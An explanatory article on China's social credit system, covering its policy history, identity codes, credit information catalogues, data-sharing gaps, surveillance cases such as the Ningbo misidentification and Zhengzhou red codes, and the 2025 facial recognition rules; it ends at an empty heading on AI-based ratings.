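# Social credit systems run by public authorities: how people and companies are scored, listed and penalised

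## What social credit means and how the idea developed

China's social credit system is a set of state policies for recording, publicising and punishing failures to obey laws or meet obligations. It applies to individuals, companies, social organisations such as charities and trade associations, and government bodies. A court can blacklist a debtor who can afford to pay a judgment but refuses, and the debtor then cannot travel by plane or high-speed train. A regulator can blacklist a company for a serious breach, and other agencies then refuse it subsidies or public contracts. A good record can bring rewards, such as faster handling of an application.

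China does not give each citizen a single national score that rises and falls with behaviour, though many people outside the country believe it does. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), by the Berlin think tank MERICS, drew on about 2,400 official documents and found that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan. It describes the result as a "system of systems". Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that the guidelines China's leadership issued in March 2025 did not create a universal score either. The belief persists partly because some cities do give residents points and authorities do grade companies.

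Authorities in other countries also score people, often using a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as commit benefit fraud. It concerns conduct that nobody has yet established, whereas a Chinese blacklist entry records that a person or company has broken a rule. European Union law uses the term social scoring for evaluating or classifying people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, with consequences for how others treat them.

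### Four things under one name

Confusion about social credit starts with the word "credit". MERICS found that Chinese official documents use related terms for financial creditworthiness, law-abiding conduct and honesty, with no clear legal definition covering them all. Four separate arrangements now share the same label.

Financial credit reporting means keeping records of borrowing and repayment. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, oversees these records through its Credit Reference Center, and all banks must supply data to it. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, a dissertation on how China's bureaucracy built the system, notes that the center also collects data from courts, government departments and telephone companies, but judges only financial reliability. Journalists often treat these records and the state's records of law-breaking as one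 system, although the two run independently, as RADII's *Into the Black Mirror* explains.

The state's own records are the core of the social credit system. Public credit information is information, such as permits, fines and court judgments, that state bodies produce or obtain in their official duties and that may enter a social credit file. Courts and agencies use it to draw up blacklists of people and companies that they have found to have committed serious violations. They usually publish these lists and penalise those listed. They also keep redlists of people and companies with good records, who receive benefits.

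Some cities run much smaller schemes that let residents collect points. MERICS compared these to airline loyalty programmes because joining was voluntary, residents with low scores missed out on minor rewards at most, and each city used its own criteria.

Commercial scores are companies' ratings of their own customers. The best known is Sesame Credit, from an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In 2015 the central bank let eight companies prepare personal credit services, but it then declined to give any of them a nationwide licence, according to Szwajnoch. Szwajnoch finds no official connection today between commercial scores and the state's system.

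### From record to penalty

A state authority first identifies someone, then records what they did, puts them on a list or gives them a score, attaches consequences and, in principle, allows the record to be corrected.

Suppose a court orders a builder to repay a loan. The court identifies the builder by a personal identity number, whereas it would identify a company by a unified social credit code. If the builder does not pay, the court records this. If it finds that the builder could have paid, it can list the builder as a judgment defaulter, the term for someone a Chinese court has listed for not carrying out a judgment they were able to carry out. Other bodies then act on the listing, and the builder has trouble buying a plane ticket or getting a government grant. Joint punishment is the term for such penalties, which several agencies impose because one agency or court has listed a person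 or company.

If the builder has since paid the debt, they can seek credit repair, the procedure by which an authority removes or stops publishing a negative record that was correct when made. If the builder never owed the money, they need to file an objection, which is a request to correct a record or evaluation that the applicant says is wrong.

The listing follows from one particular failure, and no score is involved. Scores matter more for companies because authorities also use a company's public credit information to give it a score or grade, called a public credit evaluation, and adjust how they supervise the company based on the result.

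### From unpaid debts to a national policy

China's social credit system grew out of a debt problem during the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when many companies could not pay what they owed one another. Szwajnoch traces the first corporate credit ratings to this "triangle debt". Individuals and small firms in the countryside often had no documented financial history. The central bank built a credit registry between 1997 and 2002 and developed it into the Credit Reference Center in 2006.

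Jiang Zemin, then general secretary of the Communist Party, introduced the phrase "social credit system" to top-level politics in a report to the 2002 Party congress. He was referring mainly to finance. According to Szwajnoch, the sociologist Lin Junyue shaped the idea of a national platform in 2003.

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the first blueprint in March 2007. *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007) called for records of loans, tax payments, contracts and product quality. At the time, debtors were evading their bank debts, and tax fraud, counterfeiting and illegal fundraising continued despite repeated government bans. The document also contained an early version of joint punishment, in which departments would share records tied to identity numbers so that promise-breakers "are unable to do anything once a promise is broken."

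That line addressed a weakness in enforcement. As MERICS describes, a large debtor or a firm that had broken food safety rules could once be punished by a single court or regulator and then start again elsewhere. Sharing the record between authorities prevents this. It also means that one authority's decision, even a mistaken one, can affect a person or company in matters far removed from the original case.

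Meanwhile, officials in Suining county, Jiangsu province, were trying a much broader scheme. In 2010 they began giving residents points for their behaviour as well as their finances and grading them from A to D. These grades determined residents' privileges and restrictions. Citizens and state media criticised the scheme, and the county shut it down.

The national aims widened from 2011, when a Party plenum announced four areas of work. Szwajnoch links the change to the leadership's wish to act against adulterated food and intellectual property violations. MERICS is more critical, saying that a financial rating system was becoming a "panacea for a broad set of socio-political ills". Another plenum, in November 2013, mentioned social credit in a single line of a long decision on reform. The China Leadership Monitor calls this reference "brief and innocuous".

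### The Planning Outline of 2014

Seven months later, the State Council set the direction of policy for the next six years in the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2014). The outline defines the system as one that is based on laws and standards, draws on a network of credit records covering the members of society, and uses rewards for keeping trust and constraints on breaking it. The stated objective is "raising the honest mentality and credit levels of the entire society."

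The four areas are government affairs, commerce, social conduct and the judiciary. The State Council was responding to fatal industrial accidents, food and drug scandals, commercial swindles, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic fraud. It attributed these problems to serious gaps in credit records and said that "the costs of breaking trust tend to be low". It also wanted courts to enforce more of their judgments. By 2020 China was to have the basic laws and standards, records covering the whole of society, and rewards and punishments in full operation, so that people who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step".

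The Outline calls for credit records on every individual in the country, but it does not propose a national score for citizens. In the passage on the internet, the State Council also asked for evaluations of how individual users behave online, with a record of their "credit rank", and for blacklists of people who commit serious offences online, which it said included spreading rumours. In late 2016 it spoke of exploring a "personal integrity score management system", as MERICS notes in *China's social credit score*. Officials therefore did consider ranking individuals, although no blueprint planned a single all-purpose score.

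### Consolidation and the 2025 guidelines

By 2020 the framework existed, but thousands of documents governed it, and the same conduct could lead to blacklisting in one city and no penalty in another. MERICS judged that China had missed one of the Outline's central goals, a working system for sharing information. The central government had already begun to limit the project. It barred punishments for low personal scores, and it standardised blacklisting procedures and narrowed the definition of severe misconduct in guidelines issued in 2019 and 2020. A draft law followed in 2022.

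In March 2025, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued 23 measures that set out current policy. According to the State Council's English-language notice, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads the system with the central bank, admitted at the time that rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information.

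Several of the measures in the *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025) restrain the authorities:

- Agencies must keep to a catalogue of what counts as public credit information.
- A penalty that takes away rights or adds duties must rest on a law or regulation (a local regulation is enough), and a policy document alone will not do.
- Local governments and departments may evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards, and they may not use private or non-credit information.
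- Once someone has completed credit repair, the authorities must promptly stop publishing the record, take the person or company off the relevant list and lift the penalties.

Other measures in the guidelines extend the system by adding blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and by making information sharing between agencies the default. The guidelines also call for a comprehensive evaluation of companies, for which the State Council's General Office released an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) a year later. Overall, they describe a system that is more orderly, has a firmer legal basis and, in some fields, is larger.

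### Who runs it

The NDRC and the People's Bank of China coordinate the work through a joint conference of ministries and other central bodies. By Szwajnoch's count, the conference had 16 members at its founding in 2007, 35 in 2012 and 47 in 2017. This growth roughly reflects how far the project had moved beyond finance. The courts manage the list of judgment defaulters, and individual regulators keep the lists for their own fields. The police and the propaganda authorities have only a limited supporting role, according to *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (DigiChina). Party organisations are exempt from the system.

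The system produces uneven results because so many bodies run it. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, attributes the system's shape to competition between agencies and tension between Beijing and local governments.

Companies have been the main target throughout. In April 2025 an NDRC deputy director said the national platform held over 80.7 billion records from 180 million business entities, as Xinhua reported in *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025).

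### Where the single score came from

The official language was easy to misread from the start. In *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014), Xinhua told English-speaking readers that a national system "to assess individuals and government agencies" would be in place by 2020. Foreign reporters mistook 2020, the end of a planning period, for a launch date. Scholars made the same mistake. In *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* (2018), Liang, Das and colleagues wrote that the system was on track for "full deployment on 1.4 billion citizens by 2020".

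Sesame Credit showed users a three-digit score on their phones, and MERICS thinks that it contributed strongly to the idea of a unified score. The stories about points for good behaviour came from local experiments. Together with the Outline's promise of records on everyone, the score and the experiments looked like early parts of a single system, which popular media compared to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people rate one another.

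In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence described China's social credit system as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life." Horsley replied that the system as people generally portrayed it did not exist, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*. By July 2019, Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019), reporting for The World and *Wired*, were calling much of the Western coverage outright false.

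The correction has spread slowly, and Chinese state media have not always helped. In 2025 American newcomers to the Chinese app RedNote kept asking whether China tracks citizens' behaviour and assigns them a score. The state magazine Beijing Review answered "yes" in *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, but then described the collection and publication of compliance data rather than scores for citizens.

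Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, argues on Verfassungsblog that the myth about social credit distracts from better reasons for concern. He says that if social credit is largely a way of enforcing laws, much depends on whether those laws are just, and some of them restrict speech. MERICS gives an example from Inner Mongolia, where the authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The authorities could make this threat without scoring anyone.

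## Identity numbers, shared databases and the information recorded

Suppose a local market regulator in China, which enforces food safety rules, fines a bakery company for using a banned additive. The local office records the fine as a numbered decision. A bank in another province, or a school looking for a caterer, will find the fine in public records only if officials link it to the right company, enter it in the right format and send it on.

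The record names the company and its legal representative, the person who acts for the company in law. It describes the breach and gives the legal basis, the size of the fine, any licence the regulator has suspended or revoked, and the date publication ends. These fields appear in a data list that accompanies *City Credit Monitoring and Early Warning Indicators* (2026), the central authorities' scheme for scoring cities on their social credit work.

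### Codes for companies and people

Chinese regulators identify a company by its unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier that charities and government bodies also have. The code works much like a tax number and contains no score. It came into use on 1 October 2015, according to *China's Unified Social Credit Code System Completes 11 Years* by the state broadcaster CRI (2026). Individuals, such as a company's legal representative, were easier to cover because every Chinese citizen has a personal identity number. By 2021 the authorities had largely finished giving codes to organisations, including foreign companies and NGOs, according to MERICS.

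The agency that registers an organisation assigns its code. Market regulators do this for companies, and civil affairs departments do it for charities and associations. Some organisations have received two codes, which can split a company's history across two files. Some codes have also gone to more than one organisation, which can put one company's fine in another's file. The official *Action Plan for Building the Social Credit System, 2024–2025* told agencies to correct these errors. By the end of 2025, duplicate and wrong codes averaged about 0.002 per cent of the total, according to the city indicators. If that rate held for the 180 million business entities on the national platform, about 3,600 of them would have a faulty code. Identification seems to work well compared with the rest of the process.

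### From the regulator's office to a public website

The regulator must get the bakery's fine into the national system within 20 working days of its decision. Records may pass through a regional platform first. The *Ningxia Supplementary Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025), issued by the regional planning commission and central bank branch, requires agencies in Ningxia, in north-western China, to send their records to the region's platform.

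The National Credit Information Sharing Platform is the central database through which government bodies exchange credit records. China's 2024–2025 action plan describes it as the "main hub", which is meant to cover every person and organisation, every type of credit information and every region. The platform supplies data to regulators, local governments and private credit agencies. The public can look up credit information on a website, Credit China, which the plan describes as the "main channel" for publishing it. Fines against companies can also appear in the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, a separate database of companies' violations.

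A fine recorded on Credit China can affect a company even if the company is not on a blacklist. In many places, a company that needs to show it has not broken the law can now print a credit report instead of obtaining a certificate, and cities earn points for offering this service. Any errors or gaps in the underlying records carry over into the report.

Under rules in force since July 2026, cases with relatively severe penalties pass to the authority responsible for credit supervision (LexisNexis, 2026, *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities with Serious Unlawful* conduct). That authority handles the market regulator's list of serious violators. A listing creates a second record, which can lead to joint punishment.

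### What agencies may record

The national catalogue of public credit information determines what agencies may put in a file. The current edition dates from spring 2026. It has 13 categories, is valid for two years and replaces the 2025 edition, according to a 7 April report by GMT8 Press (2026), in *National Development and Reform Commission*. GMT8 Press did not mention any changes to individual items.

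The *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information (2025 Edition)* (2025), by the NDRC and the central bank, also has 13 categories. It lists the responsible agency and the legal or policy basis for each item.

| Category | Examples from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Registration | Business registrations, registrations of religious sites |
| Court judgments and enforcement | Judgment defaulters, bankruptcy cases |
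| Administrative decisions | Permits, fines, inspections |
| Professional titles and qualifications | Professional licences, qualifying exams |
| Lists of abnormal operations | Companies that a market regulator has flagged |
| Blacklists | Serious food-safety violators, employers who owe migrant workers wages |
| Contract performance | Trainee teachers who accepted free tuition and broke their agreement |
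| Pledges | Promises that applicants made in place of paperwork for a permit |
| Evaluations | Tax and customs grades |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | Unpaid tax, breaches of data protection law |
| Honours | Top-grade taxpayers, outstanding young volunteers |
| Intellectual property | Patents that a company has pledged as security |
| Information that businesses volunteer | Utility payments, financial results |

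The catalogue treats minor and serious conduct differently, though it does not sort these items into compulsory and optional ones. The bakery's fine falls under administrative decisions, for which the catalogue sets no minimum amount. But a university, for example, can report a researcher's misconduct as credit information only if it is serious, and most of the catalogue's roughly 40 blacklists are for serious violations in a particular field. If a tip from anti-corruption investigators or prosecutors leads an agency to penalise someone for paying bribes, the agency must consult those officials before adding the penalty to a credit file.

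All other information is excluded unless a law, regulation or central policy document provides otherwise. An agency may still collect excluded information for its own work but may not use it as public credit information. No category covers camera footage or location data.

The exception for central policy documents is wide. A policy document alone can justify recording information, but not a penalty that takes away rights. For instance, the catalogue's entry for a blacklist of serious online offenders cites only the State Council's 2014 Planning Outline. The police and the press authorities are among the agencies responsible for that list.

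Most items concern businesses. The items about individuals include blacklists for people who evade military service, misuse public rental housing or cheat when applying for a professional title.

### What changed from the 2022 draft

The legal website China Justice Observer lists the 11 categories in the draft that the NDRC published for comment in September 2022. The 2025 edition added intellectual property and compliance with laws and regulations.

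The compliance category is the more important addition for anyone with a file. It covers unpaid tax, missed social insurance contributions, breaches of cybersecurity law, serious research misconduct and crimes against children, such as sexual abuse. Part of it overlaps with the older categories, because agencies could already record a fine for breaking cybersecurity law as an administrative penalty. Unpaid tax and contributions may not overlap, since a company can owe money without having been fined.

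The intellectual property category, which has little to do with misconduct, covers software copyrights and the patents and trademarks that companies have pledged as security. The legal basis cited for it is a State Council plan to help small companies borrow.

### Local additions

Local authorities can add a supplement to the national catalogue where a local regulation provides for it. Ningxia's 2025 supplement added 47 items. Nanjing's added one, on good deeds, which covers volunteering, charitable donations and acts of bravery, according to the *Explanation of the Nanjing Supplementary Catalogue of Public Credit Information (2026 Edition)*.

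Whether an unpaid utility bill enters a credit file can depend on the city. The national catalogue includes water and electricity payment records only if a business supplies them or authorises their use. The *Datong Municipal Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2024), which applies in the northern city of Datong until the end of 2026, gives water, electricity and gas payments their own category.

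The national limits also apply only to public bodies. The *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) of Chaoyang, a city in the north-east, also recognise market credit information, which credit agencies, trade associations and chambers of commerce produce in their own work. The central guidelines of March 2025 call for combining this with the credit information held by public bodies. If that happens, a narrow official catalogue will do less to limit what someone can find out about a company.

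### How complete the sharing is

The best-known figures on sharing are old. They come from a MERICS report on the system as it stood in 2021, last updated in May 2022. MERICS found that agencies effectively shared only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in various sectoral blacklist databases with the central ones. Even the best-standardised databases were no more than 90 per cent complete. MERICS blamed unclear definitions of credit, regional differences in the data and the lack of common standards and central storage. Agencies were also reluctant to share their data.

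There seems to be no later measurement of the same share. Officials prefer to publish the total number of records. Their count of 80.7 billion in April 2025 works out at almost 450 for each business entity, but a database this large can still lack an important fine. The NDRC admitted in March 2025 that agencies shared too little information, which suggests that the problem persisted, although the share may well have risen since 2021.

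Under the 2026 city indicators, the central authorities score each city out of 100, with two points available for complete reporting, two for valid data and two for punctuality. To check completeness, inspectors take penalties and permits that a city uploaded in the past month and look in the national system for decisions with earlier document numbers. If any are missing, the city has failed to report them. A city gets no points for validity if less than 80 per cent of its records meet the standard, and none for punctuality if less than 60 per cent of the valid records arrive on time. These thresholds do not show how cities perform, but the 60 per cent cut-off suggests that the designers expected a fair amount of lateness.

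Six points is a modest reward, since a city can earn as many by holding 120 publicity events about honesty in a year. The scheme also deducts up to four points when many local companies have a fine showing on Credit China, which discourages complete reporting. For example, a city where 3 per cent of companies have a visible fine loses 0.2 points for incomplete reporting if it fails to upload a tenth of its fines. If each fine belongs to a different company, the city also gains about 0.2 points because fewer companies appear to have broken the law. County-level cities have even less reason to report, because the scheme does not check whether their uploads are complete but still deducts points for visible fines. The main deterrent is a deduction of ten points a month for three months if the authorities catch a city falsifying its data.

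### How much depends on officials

MERICS called social credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring and surveillance initiatives. It relied heavily on people to investigate, report and decide, and what officials called digitalisation could mean little more than turning paper forms into digital ones and uploading spreadsheets. A 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties calls for people to assess digitally collected evidence, which MERICS took as a sign that the leadership did not want to automate such decisions.

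That description is also about five years old, and the central platform has grown since then. But the bakery's record depends on an inspector's findings and on an office that reports them correctly. Ningxia's rules make the agency that supplies a record responsible for its legality, truth and accuracy, and require the agency to have a procedure for checking records. People can catch mistakes that an automatic transfer would pass on, but their involvement also leaves room for personal and political influence, as MERICS points out. A local official who wants to protect a large employer may be able to do so just by delaying an upload.

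### Why gaps matter to those recorded

When a fine is missing from the database, the company that broke the rules gains an advantage over its competitors. If a bakery's local regulator uploads every decision and a rival's does not, both companies can commit the same breach but only the bakery will have a public record of it.

Missing records can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank issued a list of more than 200 rewards for good records, including fewer inspections and easier access to loans. Wei (2026) writes in the Xinhua report *Two Departments Make Arrangements on Incentives for Keeping Trust* that the NDRC will press agencies to send their lists of eligible people and companies to the national platform promptly. An eligible company could miss out on these rewards because an official has not sent the list.

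Timing also affects grades, because the national centre that manages the central data evaluates companies every quarter, and a record that misses one round may not count until the next. If a fine is recorded late, the bakery keeps a clean grade for a few more months, but a late update could also leave it with a bad grade after it has fixed the problem.

Inconsistent records are especially troublesome for companies that operate in several regions or industries. MERICS describes a foreign company whose serious offence was recorded on one platform but missing from another where it should also have appeared. Such companies have to check each database themselves, because an offence missing from one may still appear in another.

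The same problem arises when a record should be removed. After credit repair, the national platform must stop sending the record to regulators, local governments and private credit agencies, under NDRC rules that Chongqing's Yuzhong district circulated in its *Notice on Forwarding the Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* (2026). By then those bodies may have had the bakery's fine on file for months, and the record isn't fully removed until each of them updates its own files.

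## Facial recognition, movement tracking and other surveillance data

Surveillance can lead to an entry in a credit file even though the national catalogue has no category for surveillance data. Officials can use camera recordings as evidence for a penalty, and the penalty then goes into the file.

Chinese regulators supervise some restaurants and food businesses by remote video and measure some factories' toxic emissions in real time. MERICS found that the social credit system can use this kind of monitoring to detect rule-breakers. For example, if an inspector saw on video that a bakery's staff were using a banned additive, the regulator could fine the company. The bakery's credit file would then contain the fine but not the video.

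Social credit files bring together records that agencies already kept. MERICS and Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, both reject the belief some people hold that an algorithm calculates a single national score from camera footage and internet activity. Daum said in Asia Society's *"The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!"* that there were no indications of government bodies pooling surveillance data for social credit.

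Daum was speaking around 2020 and relied on legislation and planning documents, which might not reveal a secret arrangement with the police. But the catalogue issued since then is consistent with what he said. A secret supply of surveillance data would also fit poorly with the social credit system, which works largely by publishing who has broken which rule.

China's vast surveillance apparatus includes Skynet, a network of police cameras in cities, and Sharp Eyes, which extends camera coverage to the countryside. In 2018 the government was trying to combine the operations of more than 170 million public security cameras, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. MERICS describes a fairly clear division of labour between these projects and social credit, with the surveillance projects operating more covertly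 and going beyond the limits of the law.

### Screens that shamed jaywalkers

In 2017 traffic police in several Chinese cities began using facial recognition to catch people who crossed the road on a red light. Xinhua's *Facial recognition installed at Chinese crossroads to tackle jaywalking* (2017) describes the system in Jinan, a provincial capital in eastern China. A camera took several photographs and a 15-second video of the pedestrian, and the photographs immediately appeared on a screen at the junction. The system then compared them with pictures in the provincial police database, and an officer checked any match. Within 20 minutes the screen also showed the person's identity number and home address, with some characters hidden.

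The police then contacted the offender, who could choose a fine of 20 yuan (about 3 US dollars), a half-hour class on traffic rules or 20 minutes of helping the police direct traffic. The police also sometimes posted offenders' details on social media. They did not yet tell offenders' employers or residential communities, but might in future.

The equipment photographed more than 6,000 cases in roughly its first six weeks, but Xinhua did not report how many of these people the police identified. The number may be much lower. AAP's *Jordan Peterson gets it wrong on China's social credit system* reports Daum's view that real-time identification of jaywalkers has been unsuccessful because the software is not good enough. Vincent Brussee, who has researched social credit for MERICS, told AAP that some traffic cameras can recognise faces but that China does not use the technology widely.

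Shenzhen, a southern city of 12 million people at the time, began displaying jaywalkers in April 2017 with technology from a local company, Intellifusion. The system matched faces and number plates against police records. The display at one busy junction showed 13,930 jaywalkers in ten months, according to traffic police figures in the South China Morning Post, or about 46 a day.

The claim that jaywalking lowers a person's social credit seems to come partly from Shenzhen. The Independent's *Chinese police to use facial recognition technology to send jaywalkers instant fines* reported that the technology would count a person's offences and affect their credit rating once they reached a set limit. There is no good evidence that Shenzhen carried out this plan. The instant fines in the headline were also only planned at that stage. Li's *Jaywalkers under surveillance in Shenzhen soon to be punished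 via text messages* explains that Intellifusion was still talking to mobile phone carriers and social media platforms about sending the messages.

Officials in Weihai, a coastal city that gives residents points, considered including jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees in their scoring system but decided against it, according to MERICS. A jaywalking fine might still enter someone's file as an ordinary penalty, whether a camera recorded the offence or an officer saw it.

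### The face on the bus

On 21 November 2018, a screen in the eastern port city of Ningbo wrongly identified Dong Mingzhu, who chaired China's biggest maker of air conditioners, Gree Electric Appliances, as a jaywalker. She was not at the junction; a camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a passing bus. The screen displayed the photograph with text stating that she had just broken the law, according to Shen's *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*. It also showed her government identity number and the wrong surname, according to Engadget (2018).

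The only evidence against Dong was an image of her face that matched one in a database. An officer who looked at the photograph would probably have noticed the bus, so either nobody checked the match before it was displayed or the check was careless. Jinan's procedure required an officer to confirm each match, but the first photographs there went on the screen before anyone had checked them.

Ningbo's traffic police admitted the mistake the same day, deleted the record of the violation and said they had upgraded the system. There are no reports of a fine or any effect on Dong's credit record.

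Dong's case was unusually easy to correct. Social media users recognised her and joked about the mistake, and the bus advertisement showed that she was innocent. A person mistaken for a similar-looking pedestrian would have found it much harder to prove that they were somewhere else. Even a low error rate can produce many such cases when cameras scan large crowds.

### Tickets and identity checks

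China's travel bans on judgment defaulters require very little surveillance and no record of where a person has been. Passengers have to give an identity number when they buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket. The courts supply the identity numbers of the people they have listed, and the ticketing system blocks the sale if the buyer's number matches one of these.

In this case the ticket office receives information from the blacklist. Ticket sales create a record of people's journeys that could be very useful to the police, but journeys do not count as credit information. When someone is wrongly refused a ticket, the cause is more likely to be an error in the court's list than a mistake by a camera.

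Police use facial recognition at stations for other purposes. Li describes officers at Zhengzhou East, a high-speed rail station in central China, wearing smart glasses that could identify wanted criminals. The glasses pick a face out of a crowd, whereas a ticket check only looks up the number the buyer provided.

### Pandemic health codes

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured QR code on their phones to enter many shops, offices and stations. A green code let them in, while a yellow or red one could mean tests or quarantine. The codes drew on what people reported about their health and travel, their test results and records of places they had visited. Software assigned most of the colours under rules set by local authorities, but officials could change a person's code.

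Regions set their own standards at first, so a code from one place might not work in another. MERICS found that public bodies and private companies then quickly learned to combine their data. They soon achieved much of what the social credit system had struggled to do for years, although the task was narrower and far more urgent.

Health codes were not part of the social credit system. A red code was supposed to mean that someone might be infectious, which is neither an offence nor a sign of dishonesty. However, several cities used credit blacklists to enforce pandemic rules, listing people who had tried to evade quarantine, refused temperature checks or concealed a trip to a badly affected area. People's movements could therefore affect their credit records, although the trip itself was not the offence.

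### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from across China planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June many of them found that their health codes had turned red, even though they had no known connection to a Covid case. Without a green code they could not travel freely or enter public buildings, and some who had already reached the city ended up in quarantine.

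After an investigation, Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline inspectors announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code after arriving in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were not in the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them. The inspectors blamed two senior epidemic control officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for making the decision without authorisation. The city punished five officials in total, and Feng lost his posts.

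To single out the depositors, someone must have matched information about the banks' customers with the health code database. No algorithm had predicted that they would protest. Officials could then rely on the ordinary checks at stations and shop doors to enforce the red codes. The guards there had no way of knowing that the depositors' codes had nothing to do with health.

Critics of social credit often cite this case, which is relevant even though the two systems were separate. A red code and a court's travel ban both use a person's identity to restrict them in many places at once. But a court has to find that a debtor could have paid, and the debtor can look up the listing and contest it. The depositors had broken no rule, and the reason shown on their phones was false. They got redress because so many of them were affected at once that it became a national scandal. A single protester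 with a red code would have had trouble proving that it was deliberate.

Most places stopped checking health codes when China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. The national app that used phone location data to show which cities a person had visited closed the same month.

### What people do online

The State Council's plans for social credit have included online behaviour since 2014, and in at least one clear case a post led to a blacklisting. MERICS reports that during the pandemic the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" after they posted a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid patient. Chinese media criticised several of the pandemic blacklistings as arbitrary and unrelated to credit.

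Because the video was public, Anqing's officials only had to decide that posting it was an offence, and didn't need to collect anyone's browsing history. Guidelines that the State Council issued at the end of 2020 make such a decision harder to defend. They reserve the label "severely untrustworthy" for serious violations of the law that also threaten health and safety, disrupt the market or breach national defence duties. But the national catalogue still includes a blacklist for serious online offenders, and a local official who wants to punish a critic could try to use it.

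Attempts to use private companies' data on a larger scale have mostly failed. Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, planned to work with gaming platforms so that its "Osmanthus" scheme could deduct points from video gamers, but it never carried out the plan. MERICS found that the authorities had considered giving the big technology companies a role in the official system, then excluded them for fear of unexpected side effects and a public backlash. Some of these companies have won contracts to build social credit databases, which is different from giving the government their customers' data.

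### Xinjiang's police platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the platform. It then reverse engineered the app, taking the software apart to find out what information officials had to enter and what kinds of behaviour they had to investigate.

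According to Human Rights Watch, the platform combines data about people and flags those it classes as potential threats. The data include the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, as well as electricity use and family ties. Reasons for a flag included using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal and leaving one's home area without police permission. The app also prompted officers to investigate people whose relatives had new phone numbers or links abroad. Officials questioned those flagged and decided what to do with them. Some were held in political education camps and other detention facilities.

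None of these behaviours is strong evidence that a person is dangerous. Somebody might use more electricity because they bought a heater, or borrow a phone because their own is broken. Data on relationships make the problem worse, because a person can come under suspicion for something a cousin did. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app shows what the authorities looked for, but it cannot show how often a flag was right, and no independent body has been able to test the platform's accuracy. A correct flag is also hard to define when the authorities treat lawful behaviour as a threat.

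A person on the platform also has no obvious way to clear their name. A builder listed by a court for an unpaid debt knows what the debt is and can pay it, but someone the police have flagged for an unusual journey may never find out that the journey was the reason.

MERICS treats the IJOP in Xinjiang as a security project separate from social credit. In an essay for the European University Institute, Daum argues that reports from Xinjiang have already confirmed fears about invasive data collection and the profiling of potential criminals, but that "social credit" should not be used as shorthand for everything the Chinese government does with new data technology. Confusing the IJOP with social credit makes social credit look more automated than it is. It can also make the IJOP's consequences sound like lost points and missed rewards, when people have lost their freedom.

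### The facial recognition rules of 2025

China has had national rules specifically on facial recognition since 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, apply to any organisation or individual that decides why and how to process facial information, a definition that does not exclude government bodies.

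The rules require a specific purpose, a real need and the method that affects people least. Their main provisions are:

- Anyone who installs facial recognition equipment in a public space must need it for public security and must put up clear signs. Hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets are off limits.
- Organisations must tell people who is processing their facial information, why, and for how long they will keep it.
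- Facial information must stay on the device that collected it, unless the person separately consents to its transfer over the internet.
- Where another method would do the job, facial recognition may not be the only way for people to prove their identity.
- An organisation that stores the facial information of 100,000 people must register with the provincial cyberspace authority or a higher one within 30 working days.

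Public authorities have no blanket exemption, but other rules can override several of these duties. A law or administrative regulation can remove the duty to inform people or allow an organisation to send facial information elsewhere. Other national regulations can also override the right to an alternative form of identification. The police can therefore avoid many of the duties that apply to a shop or a gym, if they can cite a suitable rule. For example, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already allows state bodies not to inform people when doing so would obstruct their official duties. Research and algorithm training are completely exempt.

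The rules on public spaces matter most for the cases described here. The Measures do not mention public screens. They also do not define public security, so a city could argue that the term covers jaywalking. Jinan's system compared each photograph with a provincial police database. It would now need either a legal basis or the pedestrian's separate consent to send the image over the internet. Under the 2021 law, authorities may use images from equipment in public spaces only for public security, unless the person separately agrees to another use. Read strictly, this would stop a city from using its street cameras to give residents credit points.

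Enforcement is the weaker part. Anyone can complain about unlawful use, and the authority that receives the complaint must tell them the outcome. But the police are among the bodies that supervise facial recognition and also among its main users, so a complaint about a police camera may go to the police.

### Lin Jianxing's warning about AI-based ratings

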